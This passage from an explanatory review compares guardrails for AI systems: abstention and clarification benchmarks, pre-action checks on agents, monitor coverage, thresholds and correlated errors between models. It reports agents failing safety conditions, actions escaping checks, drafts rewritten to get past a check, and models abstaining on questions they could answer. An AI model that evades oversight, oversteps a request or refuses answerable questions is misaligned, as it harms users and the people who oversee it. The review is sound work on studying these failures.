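GPT-6 Astra usually gave up on a recognition question after about two tool calls, mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of them correctly every time. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 could recognise insufficient evidence while declining fewer other questions than Astra did.

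A model that abstains often may be cautious about everything. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, some of which have the right option replaced by a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions when the right option was present and on about 74% when it was absent. Across eight current models, removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. In some cases where the right option was present, the model presumably abstained because it didn't know the answer, but an abstention from Astra was still poor evidence that no option was right.

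Those tests reward holding back. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask well. It has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or garbled. One database task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, and the colleague supplied a detail only if the question was about one of the gaps. The results on the database tasks were as follows:

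| Model | Tasks solved with all details given | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. GPT-5.4 mostly failed to ask, while nearly two-thirds of Gemini's questions were about the wrong thing. The test is severe because a single unresolved gap fails a task. Even the best model tested is several releases old.

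The timing of clarifying questions mattered. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. GOV.UK Chat seems to ask its clarifying questions before it searches, so it would miss any gap that appears only after it has read the guidance.

A separate check may be better placed than the answering model to ask the user for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly in normal use. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when given retrieved documents. After the search, a guardrail can make a separate call that explicitly asks a model whether the user's question is ambiguous.

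### Compare the answers before asking

A system that recognises an ambiguity must still decide whether to ask about it. Suppose a shop allows returns for 30 days after delivery, and the customer with two kettles writes, "Can I still return my kettle?" The system can work out the answer for each kettle and compare the answers.

| Delivery dates | Answer for kettle A | Answer for kettle B | What the system should do |
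|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 days ago, B 12 days ago | Yes | Yes | Answer: "Yes, you can return either one" |
| A 5 days ago, B last year | Yes | No | Ask: "Which kettle do you mean?" |

The comparison has to cover everything she might act on. "Yes, you have 25 days left" would be right for recent kettle A but wrong for recent kettle B, which has 18 days left.

The same test works for a missing fact if the system tries plausible values for it. The test also rules out questions about things nobody knows, because no reply from the customer would lead to an answer that the sources support.

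Even when the answers differ, the model can respond without asking a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts agents' responses to vague requests into asking, stating an assumption and going ahead, and not noticing the problem. The shop's assistant could also cover both cases by saying, "You can return the kettle from last week but not the one from last year." The customer then doesn't have to answer a question. This works well when a request has two possible readings, but not when it has ten.

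Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *CLARA*, built this test into a system that answers questions about cancer data. A researcher who asks how common mutations in a gene are might mean all mutations that alter a protein or only those that cut it short. The system calculates the percentage both ways, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and asks the researcher if

$$|p_1 - p_2| > 5 \text{ percentage points} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{(p_1 + p_2)/2} > 0.10.$$

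It would answer if the two readings gave 52% and 50%, but ask for clarification if they gave 4% and 3%, because a one-point gap is large relative to such small numbers.

Of 330 ambiguities that Shukla and colleagues examined, 215 made no material difference to the result, so a system that asked the researcher about every ambiguity would have asked mostly unnecessary questions. Ambiguity about the definition of a mutation changed the result in 79 of 82 cases, while ambiguity about whether to use all tumour samples or only primary tumours changed it in 19 of 124.

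They then tested the system on 120 questions, half of which needed clarification.

| Policy | Needed questions it failed to ask | Needless questions it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Never ask | 60 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| CLARA | 0 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| A trained classifier alone identifies the ambiguity | 1 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

CLARA is cautious because it asks whenever it cannot tell which kind of ambiguity it faces. The version with the classifier alone made far fewer errors overall. With only 60 cases, CLARA's true miss rate could be as high as 6%, so its advantage on missed questions is slight. A language model wrote the test questions, each with one of three known ambiguities. A shop assistant would first have to think of the possible readings itself, and the comparison would miss any difference involving a reading it had not considered.

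### What a question is worth

Some readings are much likelier than others. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) weights each reading by its probability and estimates the value of answering immediately. In general, if reading *i* has probability *wᵢ* and answer *a* would then be worth *G(a, i)*, a truthful reply to the question is worth

$$\sum_i w_i \max_a G(a,i) \;-\; \max_a \sum_i w_i\, G(a,i),$$

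and the system should ask if this exceeds the cost of asking. The formula gives zero when one answer is best under every reading.

Suppose there is a 97% chance that the customer means last week's kettle. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a question costs her 0.05. Answering "yes" is worth 0.97 on average and asking first would raise that to 1, a gain of 0.03, so the system should answer. But if a wrong "yes" makes her pay to post a kettle that the shop will send back, it might be worth −4. Answering is then worth 0.97 − 0.12 = 0.85, and the question is worth asking. (These values are invented, and a real shop would find them hard to estimate.)

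A question can reveal more than another and still be less useful. In an example from *CLEAT* (2026), a question with many possible replies leaves the expected reward at 1/2, while one with only two possible replies raises it to 1. Similarly, if the shop sold the kettle in ten colours, asking about the colour would reveal more than asking which year she bought it, but it wouldn't help decide the refund.

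### What questions cost the user

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, measured both the benefit and the burden of asking. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, handled customer-service tasks for simulated customers who gave details only when asked. To measure burden, each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to another if it was not worth asking, for instance because the agent could have looked up the answer. When people compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time.

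| Policy | Task score (0–100) | Attention cost (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Instructions to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 |
| Ask only if the estimated information gain is high enough | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |
| The same limit, with a review of each question | 43.9 | 12.0 |

A fixed limit on questions cut the attention they required by more than half and the task score by about a tenth. The policy based on information gain did worse than unlimited questions on both measures. This may be the same problem as in the kettle-colour example, since the policy estimated how much a reply would reveal about the customer rather than how much it would improve the result. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much per unit of attention as any other model, so the right limit may differ between models.

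Asking better questions can also reduce how many a model needs to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask about details that affect a programming task and that the user is likely to know. The model matched GPT-5's success rate with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

Unlike simulated customers, people can get tired, and they can grow more trusting after a friendly exchange. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, one answer respected a buyer's wish to install the lock himself but gave a delivery time of two weeks when he needed it within one.

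People who had answered questions were more satisfied than people who had not been asked any, but they spent 55 seconds reading each answer instead of 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, against 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%), and part of the difference is reasonable, because answers that follow a question fit the user's preferences better. But better fit doesn't explain why they accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in the part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. A system that asks a question should therefore check the new draft against everything the user originally required, because the user has become less likely to do it.

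## Checks before an agent acts or publishes

An agent's action takes effect as soon as it runs. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a user can ignore a flawed chat reply, whereas a flawed action changes the environment and may be hard to reverse. The online shop, for example, can restore the old version of its returns page but cannot recall an email sent to 5,000 customers.

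Whether an action is acceptable also depends on the state of the world when it runs. Suppose the agent proposes "refund £40 on order 1182". That is correct at 10:00, but if a colleague pays the refund at 10:02, the same action is wrong at 10:05. A check that reads only the action's text cannot detect this, so it has to read the payment record just before the refund runs.

### GuardianAgentBench: feedback before each tool call

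*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 580 scenarios in six areas of office work, including customer service, email, calendars and finance. Each scenario has a user's request, a set of tools with prepared responses, and the correct sequence of tool calls. In one, a customer asks for all her orders from the past 30 days. The agent has to look up the customer and today's date, work out the date range and list five orders. In a harder version, the tool returns only three orders, with some details blank, but still gives the total as five. The agent should report the gap rather than invent the missing orders. Altered responses like these, including error messages and several matches where the agent expects one, appear in 182 scenarios.

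A run passes only if its tool calls and final answer are all correct. Naik and colleagues sort the failures into five types. The shares below are for Claude Opus 4.5 in LlamaIndex, a common framework for building agents.

| Failure | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Required call missing | Creates a calendar event without checking for conflicts | 45.8% |
| Repeated call | Calls the same unsuitable tool again and expects a different result | 22.3% |
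| Wrong or missing details | Writes a date in a format the tool doesn't accept | 15.4% |
| Wrong tool | Looks for free slots when the task requires a conflict check | 15.3% |
| Wrong order | Cancels an order before checking whether it is eligible | 1.2% |

These are ordinary mistakes, and some do little harm. A repeated lookup wastes time, while a missing conflict check can double-book a meeting.

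Three guardrails examine each proposed tool call before it runs. One checks the details of the call, one looks for a necessary step that the agent skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 and run at the same time. The possible outcomes are pass, corrective feedback and block. Feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id" goes back to the agent, which revises its plan and tries again. If the call still fails after two retries, the system blocks it permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback.

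Naik and colleagues compared the guardrails with simply adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt. The table shows the change in overall score, in percentage points, for four of the six models.

| Model | Safety instructions | Three guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The guardrails worked better than the instructions for every model, but the results cover only the three guardrails together, so they don't show how much each one reduced failures or how many tasks each one kept agents from completing.

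Without guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With the combined guardrails, it passed 30 of the 151 it had failed and failed only 2 of the 429 it had passed. Random variation between runs should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, so it is unlikely to explain the net gain of 28.

Naik and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.5%, which measures lost passes (2 in 429) rather than false alarms by the checks. If a guardrail wrongly objects to a call but the agent finds another acceptable way to finish, the scenario still passes and the false alarm isn't counted.

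The other 121 failures remained. The results don't show whether each of these runs ended with a block and an alert or with the agent carrying out the wrong action, a difference that matters more than the overall score when the action is a payment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and judged the runs. Its judgements matched human annotators' in 56 of 60 sampled cases. The same error rate across all 580 scenarios would mean about 39 wrong judgements, more than the gain of 28 scenarios. Many of these errors would affect the guarded and unguarded runs equally and cancel out. But the guardrails may steer an agent towards behaviour that the same model tends to accept as a judge.

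Missing calls are the most common failure, and these guardrails can catch only some of them. A guardrail can flag an attempt to create an event without checking for conflicts, but it has no proposed call to check if the agent skips the remaining calls and goes straight to its final answer.

### OSGuard: the same instruction on a different computer

*OSGuard* tests agents that operate a desktop computer, where the same click can be safe or harmful depending on what the computer contains. Its developers took 40 ordinary tasks their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They left the instructions unchanged but altered the files, settings or other contents of the computer to create 45 new tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser now also holds history from other sites. Deleting everything would fulfil the request but also destroy records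 the user never asked the agent to delete.

After each run, code inspects the computer to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it preserved everything it should have. In the guarded runs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview reviewed each proposed action before the agent could take it, and the agent had two retries before the run ended.

| Outcome | No guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
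| Completed safely | 28 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Completed, but broke a safety condition | 17 of 45 | 15 of 45 |
| Stopped after two retries | Not applicable | 2 of 45 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. These are too few changes to show that the guardrail has a real benefit.

A test on single actions helps explain this. People labelled 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Gemini classified 79.9% of them correctly, and its scores imply that it would wrongly block about 4% of the allowed actions and let through about 10% of the others. But on the 58 actions taken from the altered tasks, it was right only half the time. Labelling every one of those actions "allowed" would have scored 53%. (GPT-5.1 did slightly better, at 57%.)

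The guardrail receives the instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, but it cannot open another folder or scroll through the history to check what else the action would affect. If the relevant fact isn't on the screen, the guardrail can only estimate those effects. Newer models may estimate them better than these models from 2025, but they would still be missing that fact.

### Forecasting what an action will lead to

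A guardrail can also judge an action by predicting its consequences. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a "world model", here a language model that forecasts the risk of a proposed action, given the safety rules. The paper compares three arrangements. In the first, the agent has no forecast. In the second, it may ask for one and then decide for itself. In the third, a gate checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high. The agent must then propose a replacement, which the gate also checks.

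The next table covers digital workflows such as filing reports and handling complaints. Each cell gives two scores out of 100. The first measures how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, records and information, and the second measures how much of the task it completed.

| Acting model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Forecast can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
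| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The optional forecast lowered safety for two of the four models. The gate raised safety for all four, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, although GLM's task completion fell by more than 8 points. The gate did worse in simulated household tasks, where the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. So the warning in the paper's title applies more to optional forecasts and household tasks than to a gate on office work. The digital tasks used 6.3 times as many tokens with the gate as without any forecast.

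The forecasts were often poor at finding risks. When Zhao and colleagues tested them on recorded runs, some models with fairly high overall accuracy missed many risky actions. Several models also missed more risks when forecasting later steps than when forecasting the next one.

To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated text. Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They take the higher safety score as evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on the agent using valid predictions. But the gate kept its risk judgement, so it could still block risky actions. The fall in completion suggests that the agent used the explanations to find an acceptable alternative.

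Reversing the forecasts, so that the gate tended to block safe actions and admit risky ones, gave Qwen a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. The agent broke few rules because it got very little done.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the gate with observed results instead of forecasts, running each action Qwen proposed in a separate copy of the environment. Safety was 84.7 and completion 78.3, no better than with ordinary forecasts. Trying one action shows its immediate effect but not what the agent will do next.

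### When the forecast is zero

A gate can block an action, but an optional risk forecast leaves the agent to interpret the result. Zhao and colleagues describe three runs in which an agent received a forecast of zero risk and treated it as confirmation of its existing plan.

In the publication case, the agent had already verified the claims and reviewed the risks, and these checks supported release. After the zero-risk forecast, it wrote that the forecast supported publishing, then published the prepared version unchanged, without another check. The evaluator recorded no violation. The forecast therefore did no visible harm, and the agent may have been right not to check again.

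The other two runs did include violations. In one, an agent prepared a compliance report, and the forecast found no problem because the report contained no birth dates, phone numbers or similar personal data. The agent filed it, and the evaluator recorded a breach of a rule on access to neighbouring cases. The forecast may have been right about the report's contents but missed a problem with the records the agent had used. In the other run, an agent appealed to have a video restored and took the zero-risk forecast as a sign that it had met all the procedural conditions. The evaluator recorded a violation in that run, but the published account doesn't link it to the appeal.

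Three selected cases cannot show how often this happens. They do suggest that a system that publishes pages can treat a forecast of high risk as a reason to stop, but shouldn't skip a required check because the forecast risk is zero. Such checks include comparing the claims with their sources and confirming that the agent has the right page.

A gate can also block an action and then allow it when the agent proposes it again. In a household task, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned feedback that the strip should be switched off first. The agent tried, but the simulation had no way to switch it off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

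### Looking for evidence against an action

OSGuard's guardrail could use only the current screen, and forecasts can be wrong. BLACKSWAN, a method by Oh and colleagues, lets the agent gather more facts before it acts and changes what it looks for. A check usually tests whether the conditions for an action hold, but a wrong action can meet every condition tested. For example, an agent asked to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message.

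BLACKSWAN runs before any action that would change something, and it has three steps:

1. **Expect.** The model states what the action should achieve, for example "each person who attended receives a request for an equal share."
2. **Suspect.** It lists up to five specific ways in which the action could be wrong, such as "someone on the guest list did not attend."
3. **Test.** It investigates each suspicion using what it has already read or new steps that only read data, such as searching the messages. It then marks the suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or deferred.

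If the model confirms any suspicion, the system withholds the action and the model drafts another. Deferred suspicions don't block the action. The model has to write down its suspicions before it gathers new evidence, because otherwise it tends to raise only doubts that look easy to resolve.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. They got the following results on its 417 hardest tasks with Qwen3.5-27B in reasoning mode:

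| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No check before acting | 58.4% |
| A playbook of lessons from earlier tasks (ACE) | 65.5% |
| Looking for evidence that supports the action (ACCORD) | 63.5% as rebuilt by Oh and colleagues; 69.8% as first published |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% |

A task counts as completed only if it passes all its tests, some of which check for unwanted changes. The gain is large, but smaller for a stronger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which completed 77.5% of these tasks without checks and 83.5% with BLACKSWAN.

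A further experiment, with the reasoning mode off, varied the two main ideas separately.

| What the check looks for | Suspicions fixed before testing | Suspicions formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the action | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Evidence for the action | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for evidence against an action helped only when the model settled on its suspicions before looking. The version that did neither still scored 72.6%, compared with 48.0% for the agent without checks. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from the rest of the system, which includes extra steps for reading the apps' documentation and matching it to the user's words.

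BLACKSWAN also checks for omissions. When the agent tries to declare a task finished, the model lists parts of the request that may still be undone. Guardrails that examine only proposed tool calls lack this check. BLACKSWAN left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

The method needs many more model calls. It rejected 54% of the actions it checked, and on the three models where it helped most, it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as running the agent without checks. It also cannot settle an ambiguous request by reading more data. If "the attendees" could mean two different groups, the method may raise the same suspicion about every new draft. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user when this happens.

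BLACKSWAN is set to run the last draft after three redrafts, even if the check has rejected it, which would be dangerous outside a simulation. At that point, GuardianAgentBench's guardrails block the call, and OSGuard ends the run. Blocking is the better default for a payment or a public notice, and a person should probably also review any suspicion the model could not resolve.

### Actions that never reach the check

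Even a very accurate check protects only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the shop checks every page its agent publishes with the "publish page" tool. Later, a developer adds a tool for urgent notices and forgets to connect it to the check. The check's error rates haven't changed, but the agent can now publish urgent notices unchecked.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) identifies 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and works out which of them a check would cover from different positions in the system. A basic gateway, which inspects requests on their way to outside tool servers, is certain to cover only one route. A check inside the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, covers five. A check in the operating system could cover 13, but it has much less information about what each action means. For instance, it might detect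 that a program opened a file but not which tool call was responsible.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran a fixed set of 15 test actions and compared each product's own log with an independent record from the operating system. With checks in both the harness and a gateway, 8 of the 15 actions took effect unchecked. Adding the gateway gave more information about some actions but didn't cover any more routes. An operating-system product also left 8 actions unchecked. It could in principle have covered more, but it monitored only some kinds of activity.

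The test actions covered only four of the 15 routes, and a real agent may use some routes far more than others, so these counts don't mean that about half of a real agent's actions escape checking. An action counts as "checked" if it reached a check, even if the check made the wrong decision.

The share of unacceptable actions that a check stops depends on both its coverage and its miss rate. If 80% of an agent's unacceptable actions reach a check that misses 10% of them, the check stops 72% of all unacceptable actions, and the overall miss rate is 28%. Even a perfect check would leave a miss rate of 20%, because those actions never reach it. Tests that send every action through the check don't measure this gap, so an operator would have to compare the check's log with an independent record of what the agent did.

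## The cases compared, and how to choose among the five decisions

The seven cases differ in what the check can read and what it compares the draft with.

| Case | What the check sees | What it compares the draft with | Decisions available | Known error rate | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | The finished draft | A private list of numbered rules | Pass, block | None published | No one, publicly |
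| Four safety filters from 2024 | A prompt, a draft or both | Categories of harm | Pass, block | False alarms 4–19%, misses 11–50% | Hu |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | The question and the draft | Formulas translated from a document | None by itself, but its results can support all five | 1.8% of wrong answers approved, 85% of valid ones not confirmed | The developers, mostly AWS staff |
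| Source checking by three general models | A claim and its sources | Those sources | Pass, revise, verify, block | False alarms 5–9%, misses 0–15% | *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, using one annotator's labels |
| DeepResearchGuard | The draft report | Ten categories, nine of them faults | Pass, revise, block | Misses 41–61%, false alarms up to 6%, on planted faults | Its developers |
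| CLARA | The question and the data | The answers under each reading | Pass, clarify | Failed to ask 0 of 60 needed questions, asked 13 of 60 needless ones | Shukla and colleagues, its developers |
| The guardrails in GuardianAgentBench | The conversation, the tools and the proposed call | The tool's format and the steps the task needs | Pass, revise, block | 2 of 429 good runs lost, 121 of 151 bad runs not rescued | Naik and colleagues, their developers |

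These rates can't be ranked against each other because each team counted something different. Hu counted single texts, half of them harmful, while Naik and colleagues counted whole runs, in which an agent can recover from a false alarm. In four of the seven cases, the only rates come from the check's own developers. All but one of Naik's team work at Vectara, which sells one of the three agent platforms in their benchmark.

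The decisions available also depend on how much detail the verdict contains. A system can block a draft knowing only which rule it broke. To revise the draft, the system must know which passage is at fault, and to clarify, it must know which fact is missing.

### The cheapest decision

Suppose that releasing a wrong draft carries a penalty of 100, giving no answer a penalty of 10, and running a stronger check a penalty of 2. These numbers are invented, and the unit doesn't matter. The stronger check flags 80% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones, and the system blocks every draft it flags. Let *p* be the chance that the draft is wrong.

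Passing the draft costs 100*p* on average. Blocking costs 10 whether the draft was right or wrong, since the user gets no answer either way. Verifying costs

$$2 + p\,(0.20 \times 100 + 0.80 \times 10) + (1-p)(0.05 \times 10) = 2.5 + 27.5p.$$

Passing therefore has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 3.4%, verifying does from there to about 27%, and blocking does above that. These limits move a long way when only the loss from a wrong release changes.

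| Cost of a wrong release | Pass below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29% | 65% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 43% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.6% |

Between the two limits, the system should verify. If the loss from a wrong release is less than about 14, verifying never gives the lowest loss, because it prevents too little harm to justify the check. If the loss from a wrong release is 100, the same is true when the stronger check adds a loss of more than 6.75.

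The same calculation can include revising and clarifying. Suppose the system can cut an unsupported sentence from a stopped draft instead of blocking it, at a cost of 4 for the weaker answer and any remaining errors. Verifying then costs 2.2 + 23*p*, which is less than the cost of blocking until *p* reaches about 34%. Now suppose it is unclear which of two kettles the customer means. Asking her costs 1, one customer in ten leaves without replying, and the answer is still wrong 1% of the time after a reply. The total is 1 for the question, 1 for the customers who leave and 0.9 for the wrong answers, or 2.9, so asking is the cheapest option whenever *p* is above 2.9%.

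This arithmetic suggests that many guardrails block too readily. If 1% of drafts are harmful, the base-rate calculation for safety filters gives a draft flagged by Llama Guard 3 a 12% chance of being harmful. With the costs above, verifying that draft costs about 5.8, while blocking it costs 10. The case for verifying is even stronger for answers that Amazon's check holds back, because about 94% of them are correct at the shop's 5% rate of wrong drafts.

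A similar formula can help choose a filter. Hu gives the cost per text as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where FA and Miss are the two error rates, *π* is the share of texts that are harmful and *λ* is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. By this measure Hu prefers OLMo-2-7B when at most 5% of content is harmful, although it misses 54% of harmful items, because it raises few false alarms.

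But Hu's comparison leaves out the option of running no filter, which any filter should have to beat. If 5% of texts are harmful and both errors are weighted equally, OLMo's expected loss is 0.12 per text, compared with 0.05 for releasing everything. With that option included, OLMo does not have the lowest loss at any values of *π* and *λ*, because Qwen2.5-32B does better whenever OLMo beats running no filter. The margin is thin, and with about 1,400 test items it could be chance.

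### Why the probability has to be calibrated

The limits above apply to the actual chance that a draft is wrong, which a check's score may estimate poorly. Suppose a check estimates a 2% chance of error for a group of drafts, but 10% of them are wrong. The system passes them, with an average loss of 10 per draft, when verifying them would have reduced the average loss to 5.25.

The chance also varies with the task. In the tests by Naik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 out of 100 on tasks that needed one step and 51.2 on tasks that needed seven, where each step depends on the one before. One average for all tasks would make the system too strict with short tasks and too lenient with long ones. (Many of these failures are harmless, so a failed task should not automatically count as a cost of 100.)

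Hu compared the probabilities behind each model's verdict with the confidence score, from 1 to 10, that the model gave when asked. For all six general models, the score was closer to the real accuracy, but the probabilities were better at ranking the likely mistakes first. So the score may be the better guide to how large the risk is, while the probabilities are better for choosing which drafts a person should read.

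Calibration measured on one mix of drafts may not hold on another. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence was off by about 3 percentage points on harmful items and by about 73 on harmless ones. Its calibration would look far worse on ordinary traffic, where most items are harmless, than on Hu's test, where half are.

Pu found a related problem with BeliefRAG's estimate of whether a question is answerable. Before calibration, the typical score varied by 0.35 across the six question sets, so a threshold of 0.50 was strict on one set and lenient on another. Calibrating on a single set reduced that spread to 0.05.

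If the system can only answer or not answer, the threshold of 0.50 is right when a wrong answer is exactly twice as bad as no answer. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 and no answer a penalty of 10, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. BeliefRAG's score cannot go above about 0.79, so it could never meet that threshold.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold without requiring a calibrated score. They use a sample of past drafts that people have labelled right or wrong to find the threshold that would have kept errors in that sample below a limit, with a small correction for sample size.

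*CARE* (2026), which applies the idea to medical summaries, sets out the version known as conformal risk control. For each of *n* labelled drafts, let *Lᵢ(λ)* be 1 if the draft is wrong and would be released at strictness *λ*, and 0 otherwise. (This *λ* is a setting, unrelated to Hu's cost ratio.) A stricter setting can only lower these losses. The method picks the least strict setting for which

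$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the next draft as a wrong release. This ensures that the chance that the next draft is wrong and gets released is, on average, at most *α*.

Suppose the online shop has 999 labelled drafts, 50 of them wrong, and wants at most 1% of all its drafts to be wrong releases. The formula allows nine wrong releases in the sample, since (1 + 9)/1,000 = 1%, so the shop relaxes the threshold until it would have released nine of the 50 wrong drafts and no more. With fewer than 99 labelled drafts, the shop could not set a 1% limit unless its strictest setting blocked everything, because the formula would give more than 1% even with no wrong releases.

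*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) notes that the method treats the language model as a black box and that the loss can be something other than a yes-or-no error, such as excess cost in dollars. The shop could therefore limit the average refund its assistant wrongly promises, if the loss has a maximum. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) uses two thresholds to choose between a single answer, a set of possible answers and no answer. These thresholds resemble the pass, verify and block limits, though a user who receives a set of answers has to do the verifying.

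The guarantee limits wrong releases as a share of all drafts, not as a share of released answers. If the shop releases only a tenth of its drafts, a 1% limit would allow one in ten released answers to be wrong. The limit is also an average over all topics, so answers about product guarantees could be much worse than answers about delivery. A system that never answers would satisfy the guarantee, as *Pause and Reflect* (2026) notes, so developers still have to measure how many good answers the threshold holds back.

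The method also assumes that the labelled cases and the future ones are exchangeable. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines this to mean that their joint probability distribution stays the same however the cases are reordered. In practice, the next draft has to be as typical of the sample as any draft already in it. If the shop changes its returns policy, switches to a new model or attracts users who are trying to fool the check, the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't apply to drafts the model has rewritten to get past the check if the sample contains only first drafts.

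In Pu's results, when the evidence came from web snippets instead of Wikipedia, the chance that BeliefRAG scored an answerable case above an unanswerable one fell from 0.775 to 0.651, where 0.5 is guessing. Moving the threshold cannot fix this, because the score itself has become less informative. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) lists several conformal methods for data that drift over time, but an operator would still need newly labelled drafts to notice that the old threshold had stopped working.

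### Why a second check helps less than it seems to

An operator who cannot find one good enough check may run two. Suppose each misses 20% of wrong drafts. If their misses are independent, 4% of wrong drafts get past both (0.20 × 0.20). But if the second check misses 60% of the wrong drafts that the first misses, 12% get past both (0.20 × 0.60), or 60 out of 500 instead of 20.

This would not show in the second check's own miss rate. That check still catches 80% of wrong drafts overall, but it catches 90% of those the first check stopped and only 40% of those the first check missed. Overlap does reduce the total share of right drafts flagged. If each check wrongly flags 5% of right drafts, two independent checks together flag 9.75%, while two that share 60% of their false alarms flag 7%.

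Several recent studies found that language models do tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% matches the invented one above only by coincidence. It covers questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often one errs when the other does.)

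More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Using a different company's model helped surprisingly little. With accuracy held constant, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard and about 7 points more often on the second, where sharing an architecture added a further 8 points.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It often overrated models from its own company even more. A guardrail that uses a model to check facts from memory has the same weakness.

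Later work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

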